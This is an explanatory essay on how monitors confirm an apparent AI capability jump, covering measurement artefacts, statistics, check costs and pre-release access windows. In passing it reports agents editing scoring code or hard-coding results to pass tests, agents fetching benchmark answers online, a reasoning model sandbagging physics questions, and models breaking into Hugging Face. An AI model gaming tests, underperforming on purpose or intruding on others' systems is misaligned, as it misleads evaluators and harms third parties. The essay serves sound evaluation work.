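# Confirming an AI capability jump: how much to check before issuing a warning

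## What a capability jump is and why it has to be checked

A capability jump is a rise in what an AI system can do that is clearly larger than expected from the earlier trend. Companies, government institutes and independent researchers watch for jumps because a model that suddenly gets much better at, say, breaking into computer networks leaves people less time to prepare than one that improves at the expected rate. The first sign is usually a test score far above the expected one, which may be misleading. An artefact is an apparent jump that comes from the measurement rather than the model's ability. A check is any test or inspection meant to tell a real jump from an artefact. A warning tells people who can act that a jump has happened or probably has.

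Checks require money, time and access to the model. The confirmation delay is the time between first seeing a jump and issuing the warning, and every day of it shortens the lead time the warning was meant to give. So a monitor has to decide how much checking is worth the delay.

### Where the number comes from

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models with each other and over time. An agent benchmark tests agents, which *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes as systems that plan and act in complex environments with limited human input. Each task, such as repairing a faulty program or changing an airline booking, takes the agent many steps. A grader, often software, then marks the result as a pass or a fail.

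The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it tools, prompts and a budget during a test. Kirgis and colleagues reserve "scaffold" for the tools and prompts and "harness" for the infrastructure that hosts and grades the run, but acknowledge that the boundary blurs in practice. Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting a model to show its full ability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes this process at METR, a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities. Staff try the new model on a small practice set, choose a harness that suits it, and fix spurious failures before running the real test on separate tasks.

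METR also introduced the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a falling curve $p(t)$ for the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half, or $p^{-1}(0.5)$ in the notation of Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). For GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, it is about 4 minutes. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can keep working.

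### The trend and the scale

A jump is measured against a prediction, so an error in the prediction is as bad as an error in the score. The prediction usually comes from plotting past models' scores by release date and fitting a curve. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and judged each curve by how well it predicted later results. On three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts, Epoch AI found no acceleration.

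Because the slope has changed, monitors who still use the old trend line will see ordinary progress as a series of jumps. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic put the pace of progress at roughly twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Personal forecasts also go out of date quickly. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster who now works at METR made predictions for 2026 on 14 January and a month later found the ones on software engineering "much too conservative".

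The apparent size of a jump also depends on the scale used to measure it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure has units of constant size. If time horizons were proportional to ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, two successive Anthropic models, would be larger than all the progress before it. Nguyen and Fithian found a milder form of the problem in METR's data. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis calls his conclusion a counsel of despair, but he accepts that scores mostly put models in the right order. A monitor can therefore say with some confidence that a model beat the prediction on a given test, but with much less confidence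 how much its ability increased.

### An invented case

Suppose a new model attempts an agent benchmark of 50 tasks. The trend predicted that it would solve 20 (40%), but it solves 30 (60%). These numbers and everything calculated from them are illustrative.

Could this be luck? If the model's true success rate is still 40%, and each task is an independent draw, the number of successes $X$ follows a binomial distribution and

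$$P(X \ge 30) = \sum_{k=30}^{50} \binom{50}{k}\, 0.4^k\, 0.6^{50-k} \approx 0.0034,$$

which is about 0.3%. Put another way, the standard error of the score is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6 / 50}$, or 7 percentage points, and the model landed almost three standard errors above the prediction.

That would be fairly convincing for a single test of a single model. But a monitor who follows 20 models on 10 benchmarks has 200 model-benchmark pairs. If every pair yields a new score each month, we expect about $200 \times 0.0034 \approx 0.7$ scores a month to be this high by luck alone. The monitor should therefore expect about one such fluke every month or two even if no model has jumped.

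The calculation also assumes that the 40% prediction is exactly right. If progress had sped up and the correct prediction were 50%, a score of 30 or more would occur one time in ten. Treating the results as independent is another simplification. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results only on the rest. Scores from repeated runs on the same 50 tasks would therefore vary less than the formula implies. Most of the chance variation comes from which tasks are in the benchmark, and rerunning the same tasks doesn't reduce it.

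The 0.3% is the probability of the score if there was no jump, not the probability that the jump is unreal. To calculate the probability that the jump is unreal, a monitor needs the base rate, which is the share of past apparent jumps of the same kind that proved real. The monitor also needs the likelihood ratio for each check, which is how much more probable the check's result is if the jump is real than if it is an artefact.

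### How artefacts arise

Testing the model on enough new tasks will remove the effect of luck on its score. Other artefacts are harder to remove, because a flawed test will inflate the score again each time it is repeated.

- Leaked tasks. The model may have seen the tasks or their answers in training, or may find them online during the test. Testers guard against this with held-out tasks, which they keep private. The harness can leak as well. The team behind the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that an official agent for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had real test examples in its prompt, and found it only after finishing the runs.
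- A cheated or faulty grader. An agent can edit the scoring code, or the tests can be too weak to catch a wrong answer. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 records of agent runs on 15 benchmarks and found shortcuts to be common on some of them. They call a score misleading only if the benchmark exposed a shortcut, the agent's run made use of it and the grader gave credit for the result. The effect can be large. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts how Aleithan and colleagues, in 2024, went through one agent's apparent successes on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, and removed those with leaked solutions or weak tests. The score fell from 12.47% to 3.97%. That was one agent with one model, so the size of the drop says little about others.
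- A changed harness or compute budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the budget on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, from 1 million to 10 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Scores rose by 11.7 percentage points on average, though with wide variation. That is more than half of the invented 20-point surprise, with no change of model. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a far bigger increase added 0.3 points. Small edits to the harness matter too: in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), having the agent stop and report a difficulty before it went on raised both its score and its use of compute on a set of puzzle games.
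- A mix-up of model versions. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from one moment in its training, and two checkpoints can share a name, as the two that the UK AI Security Institute tested of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did. Someone who files the later one's score under the earlier one's date has manufactured a jump.
- A benchmark near its ceiling. Once a model solves almost everything, the estimate hangs on a handful of tasks and on the statistics. In May 2026 METR marked time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it then had.

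METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing an analysis mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. An error that inflates mainly the newest points is the worst kind for a monitor because it looks just like a jump on a chart. Errors common to all models do less harm. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic mistake in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Most of such an error cancels if the trend and the new score go through the same analysis.

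### Real jumps that do not show

Weak elicitation can hide a real jump. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gain more from large budgets, so a test with a fixed, modest budget underestimates frontier capabilities by more as models improve. Kirgis and colleagues list simpler causes of underestimation. A scoring bug in one of METR's task sets led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a model can be marked as failing a task because it lacked the necessary tools or refused. They also cite a case of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty.

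Saturation can also hide improvement at the top of the scale. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are near the highest observed and no longer reliably separate those models. It found saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks it examined. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), the five best models on SWE-bench scored within 1.3 points of each other, while their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, still spanned 9.1 points. A large improvement in software skill would have had little room to appear on SWE-bench.

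METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even its expanded task set "nearly saturated". The full title of the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also includes the words "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that update added tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. An unremarkable score on an old benchmark is therefore poor evidence that no capability jump has occurred.

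### Three ways to fail

A monitor can issue a false alarm, warning of a jump that turns out to be an artefact. It can also miss a real jump, or identify one but warn too late for anyone to act.

Suppose a real jump has raised the true success rate in the invented case to 55%. The monitor has to choose how many successes count as an apparent jump. The figures below account for luck but no other artefacts.

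| Bar for an apparent jump (illustrative) | Flukes per month among 200 pairs | Chance of catching the real jump |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 50 tasks | 0.7 | 29% |
| 27 of 50 tasks | 6 | 61% |
| 100 of 200 tasks | 0.5 | 93% |

With 50 tasks, lowering the bar catches more real jumps but also lets in about nine times as many flukes. Using 200 tasks improves both figures, but somebody has to find, run and grade another 150 tasks, which delays the warning. One way to ease this conflict is to issue a warning before the checks are finished, label it provisional, and withdraw it if necessary.

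How to weigh a missed capability against a false alarm depends on the consequences of each. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that developers may deliberately put too many models through further assessment, since missing a harmful capability is worse than running extra tests. That is sensible for a company deciding whether to test further, but it does not settle whether to warn outsiders, where a mistake causes a public false alarm rather than a few more tests.

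### Who monitors, and whom they warn

The developer sees a jump first and is best equipped to check it. It can test checkpoints during training, search the training data for leaked tasks and rerun a test on any budget. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers also decide in advance how large a rise in performance will trigger a fuller assessment. The first people to warn are the company's own managers, who decide whether to continue training or release the model, followed by governments and other developers.

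An outside evaluator with early access tests a model during an access window, the period before release when such testing is allowed. The UK AI Security Institute does this from within government. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also gives technical help to the European AI Office and describes its purpose as informing the public. Such an evaluator may know more than it can publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

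Outsiders with public access have the released model, the published scores and whatever raw data others post. Epoch AI's trend study and ErnestScribbler's reanalysis both used this kind of material. Outsiders mostly warn the public, journalists and legislators, and they can show all their evidence. They cannot inspect the training data or compare checkpoints, and they usually start only after the model is in general use.

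## What each check costs in money and computing

Most checks on an apparent jump involve running an agent again. If an agent attempts $n$ tasks $r$ times each, at an average price $c$ per attempt, the computing cost is $n \times r \times c$. Some checks also need hours of skilled human work, and in the most thorough checks, wages far exceed the computing cost.

### What one run costs

The 21,730 agent runs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, each a single attempt at one task, cost about \$40,000 across nine models and nine benchmarks. That averages \$1.84 per run, but costs vary widely. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, a cost survey from April 2026, lists prices from 12 cents to thousands of dollars for one full pass through a benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives medians for some of the same benchmarks.

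| Benchmark | One full pass | Price range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 customer-service tasks | \$0.31–\$180 | \$22 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software repairs | \$4–\$1,600 | \$163 |
| GAIA | 165 research questions | \$7.80–\$2,829 | \$140 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning contests | about \$5,500 | – |
| PaperBench | 20 papers to replicate | about \$9,500 | – |

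Part of the spread comes from the price of the model. Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash. The harness also affects the cost. The survey cites Exgentic, a \$22,000 project that found a 33-fold difference in cost between agent setups on identical tasks.

Some published prices overstate what a buyer would pay today, because agents resend their whole history at every step and providers charge less for text they have already processed (cached text). The \$2,829 figure for GAIA does not include that discount. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of models, began reporting in June 2026 how caching affects cost.

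Prices also go out of date quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. This decline is little help to someone checking a jump, because they have to test the newest model at whatever price its developer charges. According to The Decoder, running Artificial Analysis' full set of benchmarks cost \$9,940 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, twice as much as on Claude Opus 4.8. But testing a new model is not always expensive. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026) lists \$0.82 a task for Fable 5 and \$5.14 for OpenAI's Sol Ultra, so 50 tasks would cost \$41 on Fable 5 and \$257 on Sol Ultra.

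SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50 tasks, like the benchmark in the invented case, so its median price of \$163 is a reasonable guess for one run there. If a skilled person costs \$100 an hour and a specialist who can do very long tasks costs \$310, the illustrative bills are roughly as follows.

| Check | What it can expose | Illustrative bill |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run once | Luck within a run, technical faults | \$160 |
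| Regrade the 30 successes by hand | A faulty or cheated grader | \$750 |
| Have an AI read all 50 transcripts and a person read 10 | Shortcuts, looked-up answers, harness bugs | \$1,100 |
| Run the tasks offline, then reworded | Leaked tasks | \$2,800 |
| Rerun six earlier models with the new harness and ten times the budget | A change of harness or budget | up to \$9,800 |
| Write and run 50 held-out tasks | Leaks, tuning to the old benchmark | \$41,000 |
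| Get two human baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks | A benchmark near its ceiling | about \$1 million |
| Run an uplift trial with 190 specialists on 32-hour tasks | Ability that does not help people in practice | \$1.9 million |

### Repeating the run

The tester reruns the model on the same tasks with nothing changed. This can reveal a crashed server or a lucky streak, but not a leak or a weak grader.

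Repeating the test once is often enough. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran coding agents on 45 hard software repairs, then reran many of the setups. Typically about 13% of the tasks switched between pass and fail, but the changes largely cancelled out, and no two runs of the same setup differed by more than three in the number of tasks passed. The surprise in the invented case is larger, at ten tasks.

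Researchers who want a reliable measurement often ask for many more repeats. With eight, the leaderboard's \$40,000 becomes $8 \times 40{,}000$, or about \$320,000. Eight repeats do show how consistent an agent is. The cost survey cites a case on TAU-bench where performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times out of eight. But they are a poor way to find out whether a score is above trend. If $B$ is the variance in success rates between tasks and $W$ the average variance within a task, the standard error of the score is

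$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(B + \frac{W}{r}\right)}.$$

Repeated runs shrink only $W$. Suppose a model always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time, which is close to METR's finding for GPT-5. Then $B$ is 0.167 and $W$ is 0.083. With 50 tasks, going from one run to eight cuts the standard error from 7.1 percentage points to 6.0. Spending the same money on 400 different tasks, attempted once each, would cut it to 2.5 points, but someone has to write those tasks first.

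### Auditing the grader

An audit starts with a person checking whether each attempt that the grader passed really solves the task. Checking 30 attempts at 15 minutes each takes seven and a half hours.

Before paying for that, the tester can run the grader on an agent that does nothing. This costs almost nothing because the agent never calls a model. According to the survey, such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of TAU-bench.

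Auditing some of the failures is also worthwhile. Princeton University's live leaderboard, *HAL*, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 77.8% on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published papers, but at 95.5% after manual grading. The difference is eight tasks out of 45. If a monitor compared a hand-graded new model with machine-graded old ones, a correction of this size would account for most of the 20-point surprise in the invented case. The older models used to estimate the trend therefore need the same grading, which adds to the cost unless somebody has kept their results.

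When a language model does the grading, regrading the results with another model can cost more than the original test. On PaperBench, grading with OpenAI's small o3-mini model costs \$66 a paper, or \$1,320 for all 20. Grading with the larger o1 would cost about \$830 a paper, or \$16,600 in total, roughly double the \$8,000 cost of the agent's attempts.

### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records what the agent wrote and did during an attempt. Reading it can reveal how the agent got its answer, which can't be determined from the score alone. If the tester kept the transcripts, nobody has to pay to run the model again.

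The transcripts are long. The 21,730 attempts on the leaderboard produced more than 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 each. A person would need hours to read one word for word, so testers increasingly use an AI to read them. Fifty transcripts of that length total 5.75 million tokens, which Fable 5 can read once for about \$58 at its price of \$10 per million input tokens. Having a person spend ten hours checking ten of them costs \$1,000, which is nearly all of the total cost in this example.

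The leaderboard team used Docent, a tool that uses language models, to search 1,634 transcripts for shortcuts, broken instructions, tool failures and other predefined behaviours. It found eight cases in which an agent had found the benchmark's answers online, as well as agents that wrote plausible results directly into their code to satisfy the tests. The researchers then read a sample of the flagged transcripts. Reading only flagged transcripts shows how often a flag is wrong but not how many shortcuts the tool missed, so a monitor should also have people read some unflagged ones.

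Investigating a complicated incident costs far more. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about \$400,000 in API credits, which pay for calls to a model, to investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. OpenAI supplied the credits for free. Few outside groups could have paid for them, and an evaluator that relies on such gifts depends on the company it is examining.

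### Testing for leaked tasks

Answers looked up during the test and answers remembered from training need different checks.

To check that the agent isn't looking up the answers, the tester disconnects it from everything except the model and runs the tasks again. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub, which hosts the repaired software, in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and started again offline. For the invented benchmark, the offline run costs another \$163, but it is only possible if the tasks don't need the web.

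Answers remembered from training are harder to find. A developer can search the training data for the text of the tasks, which takes little computing but requires access to the data. Outsiders can reword the tasks, change names and numbers, and see whether the score falls. At half an hour a task, rewording 50 tasks takes 25 hours, or \$2,500, plus the price of a run. Liu and Han cite work by Mahmud and colleagues that found that the harness affected which model coped best with rewording, so a fall in the score may have nothing to do with memory.

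### Matching the harness and the compute budget

The cheaper way to match conditions is to run the new model with the old harness and budget, which costs about as much as an ordinary run. This lets a monitor check whether the result is still surprising under the old conditions, but it may understate the new model's capability, since McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gain more from large budgets. Running the earlier models under the new conditions is more expensive. Six earlier models would require six runs, costing \$978, and a tenfold budget could raise that to \$9,780.

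Published comparisons disagree about whether the harness is likely to explain a jump. Liu and Han cite one study in which five harnesses on the same model scored up to 27.4 points apart. But one of those harnesses scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, so the study partly measured how well the harness was connected. In Liu and Han's own comparison of seven models in three finished products (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode), swapping the harness changed about as many results as rerunning the same one. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) similarly found that a purpose-built accounting harness gave a statistically significant gain to only one of eight models, Grok-4.5, which improved by 7.5 points.

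The exceptions don't follow a rule that a monitor could apply in advance. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue answers that hit a length limit, but it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model. Scores from two good harnesses probably won't differ by 20 points, but a badly connected harness could produce a gap that large, and so could a benchmark-specific harness that earlier models were not tested with.

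Liu and Han estimate that a 45-task benchmark would reveal a difference of a dozen points between harnesses only about half the time. A 445-task benchmark would reveal a difference of about 5 points four times in five, but would cost roughly ten times as much.

The choice of harness also changes the cost of every other check. In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models and three to four times as much with another. The 33-fold spread in the Exgentic project is therefore an extreme, not a typical markup. A more expensive harness doesn't reliably score better. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), a harness called Nanobot cost 2.97 times as much as OpenClaw with the same OpenAI model, but fully solved 25% of the tasks, compared with OpenClaw's 31%. Nanobot averaged 38 requests to the model per task, while the other harnesses averaged 9 to 15.

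### Running held-out tasks

Testing on held-out tasks of the same kind and difficulty helps distinguish a real improvement from a gain due to leaked answers, because only a real improvement should carry over. If a private set of such tasks exists, the check costs one run for the new model and one for each earlier model that has no score on it yet. At \$163 per run, seven runs cost about \$1,100.

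Benchmarks often have no held-out set. In a 2024 review by Kapoor and colleagues, described in the cost survey, 7 of 17 agent benchmarks had none, and another five had one that did not test the right kind of generalisation. Without a suitable one, the monitor must pay someone to write the tasks. At a day's work each, 50 tasks cost \$40,000 before any model attempts them.

In cybersecurity, the software flaws needed for testing can alone cost more than that. In a realistic hard test, a model must find and exploit a flaw that nobody has published, known as a zero-day. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, puts the price of one at \$50,000 to \$100,000 in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026. He would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, fifty such tasks would cost \$2.5 million to \$5 million. One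 AI company suggested to Canal that its model could hunt for new flaws on the open internet. That would save the purchase price, but it would mean running the test on other people's systems.

### Why the number of tasks is hard to cut

All these checks take more money and computing as the number of tasks grows, so the obvious way to save is to use fewer tasks. This works well for static benchmarks, where a model answers questions without tools or further steps. Perlitz and colleagues found in 2023 that HELM, a large Stanford test suite, gave nearly the same ranking of models with 100 to 200 times less computing. Other researchers cut MMLU, an exam of 14,000 questions, to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. Such cuts are possible because these tests have thousands of short questions, most of which separate the models in the same way as others in the set.

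An agent benchmark may start with only 50 tasks, so there are far fewer to remove. Each task is a long chain of actions whose outcome depends partly on chance, and the results depend on the harness as well as the model. Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks solved in 30% to 70% of past attempts. The information a task gives about ability is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its success rate. This is greatest at one half, and a task that every agent or no agent solves doesn't help compare them. The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on the benchmarks where it was usable. According to the survey, the saving is 2 to 3.5 times.

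Tests that require training a model can hardly be shortened, because they measure the trained model and half a training run produces a different one. The Well, a collection of scientific datasets, requires 80 training runs of 12 hours each to evaluate one new model design. That takes 960 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, and costs about \$2,400. MLE-Bench, where agents build machine-learning systems for 75 contests, takes 1,800 chip-hours on a cheaper processor.

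A more serious problem for a monitor is that these savings preserve rankings but not scores. Ndzomga found that the rank correlation between the small set and the full one stayed at 0.90 or above, where 1 means an identical order. But $R^2$, the share of the variation in full scores that the small set could predict, fell from 0.90 to 0.65 when the agents used an unfamiliar harness. A correct ranking doesn't show how far a score lies above the trend. Ndzomga would keep full runs for "major capability transitions", among other uses, which is the situation a monitor faces.

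A monitor could partly solve this problem by recalculating the trend on the same small set, if earlier models' results on each task are available. The comparison would be fair but noisy, because using 20 tasks instead of 50 raises the standard error from 7 points to 11. A model that has really jumped may also solve nearly all the tasks of medium difficulty, and its lead would then have been clearest on the hard tasks that were discarded.

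*EarlyEval* (2026) tries to save computing by stopping an attempt once its outcome looks predictable, without removing any tasks. It bases the prediction on clues such as the reference answer and records of how other agents did. I expect this to work least well on a model that behaves unlike its predecessors, which is the case of interest here.

### Writing new tasks with human baselines

When a model has outgrown the existing tasks, rerunning them adds little. The tester needs harder ones, and to place them on the time-horizon scale, skilled people must do them against the clock. Suppose the new set has 50 tasks of 32 hours each, with two people timed on every task:

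$$50 \times 2 \times 32 = 3{,}200 \text{ hours}.$$

The baselines alone can easily cost more than \$1 million, or a little over \$310 an hour. Writing the tasks, testing them and replacing people who give up all cost extra.

Human work costs far more than computing even on shorter tasks. A single AI pass through RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research-engineering problems, costs \$140 to \$840 in chip time. The human baseline took experts 71 attempts of up to eight hours each, or up to 568 hours in total. At the same \$310 an hour, that would cost up to about \$176,000.

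Human baselines also get more expensive as AI improves. If models can handle tasks twice as long, each baseline takes twice as many hours, and falling token prices don't offset that cost. A monitor who only wants to know whether a jump is real can avoid much of the expense by running the earlier models on the new tasks and comparing scores directly. The monitor needs human times when the warning has to state how long a task the model can now complete. Even then, rough estimates may be enough for the trend, since ErnestScribbler found that systematic errors in the human times barely changed the trend's doubling time.

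### Running an uplift trial

An uplift trial measures how much the model helps people. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without it, then compare the results. Unlike a benchmark, the trial can show that a model gives little help to someone doing a job even though it passes tests that resemble that job. It can also reveal help that a benchmark missed.

The expense comes from the number of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 40% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

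$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{(0.6 - 0.4)^2} \approx 95$$

participants, or 190 in all. If each spends eight hours on one task at \$100 an hour, their time costs about \$150,000. With specialists on 32-hour tasks it comes to \$1.9 million. These figures are illustrative and leave out supervision, equipment and the model's own bill. Halving the effect that the trial must detect roughly quadruples the number of people.

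Trials with software developers, such as those METR ran in 2025, can save money by using work that the participants would have done anyway. A trial on laboratory work also requires paying for the laboratory. In either case the cost is mostly people's time, so cheaper computing won't bring it down much.

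## How long the checks take and what access they need

A monitor with enough money can run all 50 tasks of a benchmark at once, but a person timed on a 32-hour task still needs 32 hours. The length of a check is roughly

$$D = S + \frac{P}{k},$$

where $P$ is the time that one machine or person would need for the work that several can share, $k$ is the number sharing it, and $S$ is the time for steps that have to follow one another. Extra money raises $k$. It does much less for $S$, which includes debugging, settling disputed scores and waiting for a developer's permission.

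### What more money can speed up

Running the model is the easiest part to speed up. For a time-horizon evaluation, METR runs every task six times, about 1,000 runs in all, which in theory should take about a day. If it does, doubling the number of machines saves half a day. In practice, the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, because staff first have to get the new model working with METR's systems and often have to restart runs when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Software and staff then flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people review those runs before METR settles the scores.

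Publication can take longer still. METR posted a time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the day after its launch, but took 15 days for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25 for Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026 it had no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. So a missing METR figure is not evidence that a model is on trend.

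Running attempts in parallel also requires the developer's cooperation. Suppose the developer's interface accepts five attempts at a time and each lasts two hours. One pass through 50 tasks then takes 20 hours, and eight passes take 160 hours, nearly a week. A tester with more money would wait just as long unless the developer raised the limit.

Human baselines take at least as long as the tasks. The 3,200 hours of baselines for fifty 32-hour tasks would occupy ten specialists for eight weeks. A hundred specialists could finish in four working days, but adding more would not speed it up, because each baseline takes one person 32 hours. As METR noted in February 2026, most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took people eight hours or less, so a baseline usually fitted into a working day. Once models can do tasks that take a person a month, each baseline for those tasks will take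 a month. A monitor can avoid some of this delay by commissioning tasks and baselines before any jump appears.

Uplift trials are slower because researchers have to design the trial, recruit participants and often get approval from an ethics board before anyone starts work. In laboratory trials, they also have to wait for cells to grow, which more money can't speed up.

An outside evaluator also has to agree terms with the developer before testing an unreleased model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists safeguards a developer may want, including non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and supervised rooms for reading documents. The developer's staff have to arrange these, possibly while preparing the release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a dedicated liaison to save time.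 The evaluator has its own conditions. METR, for example, will run its private tasks on an openly available model only through a provider that retains no data, because a stored copy of the tasks could end up in training data.

### Documented access windows

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists how long pre-release tests lasted, based on system cards (the documents that developers publish about new models) and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and a person spot-checked it. The list leaves out tests whose length nobody disclosed, so it may not be typical of the industry.

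| Model | Release | Evaluator | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | less than a week |
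| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio (biological risks) | 8 days |

The two figures for o3 and o4-mini agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

The usual standard for these windows is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. It describes at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for external evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. Only the GPT-5 window comes close. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release on 7 August, but its active work took three weeks. The UK institute had only three working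 days for Claude Opus 4.6.

A short window limits which questions an evaluator can investigate. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, before the launch on 5 February. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. More computing power would not have helped, because the experiments did not exist yet. Declining was probably better than publishing a weak all-clear, but it left everyone else without Apollo's view of the model.

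Evaluators can also have less testing time than the length of their access suggests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week with Claude Opus 4.5, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming (deliberately trying to make the model misbehave). If a new checkpoint arrives halfway through, the evaluator has to repeat some tests or report on a model that differs from the one the public will get. METR tested an earlier checkpoint during its week with GPT-4.5.

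Some outsiders stayed much longer in the second half of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, a little over eleven weeks. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in how the company monitored its own AI agents. Neither project tested a new model before release, so neither shows that the windows in the table have grown.

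### What each level of access allows

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time. They call model access black-box if evaluators can only send requests and read the replies, grey-box if they can also see some of the model's internal numbers, and white-box if they can see everything and retrain the model. Black-box access covers several quite different arrangements.

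Anyone with an account can use the public interface to repeat a run, try reworded tasks or run held-out ones. But rate limits may allow too few attempts for a statistically significant result, and the released model's safeguards can hide its capabilities.

Developers can give evaluators a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not learned to refuse, and can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. Testers can then measure the model's ability separately from its tendency to refuse. For a monitor who suspects a jump in hacking or biology skills, this access may matter more than any number of repeat runs, and outsiders cannot get it through the public interface.

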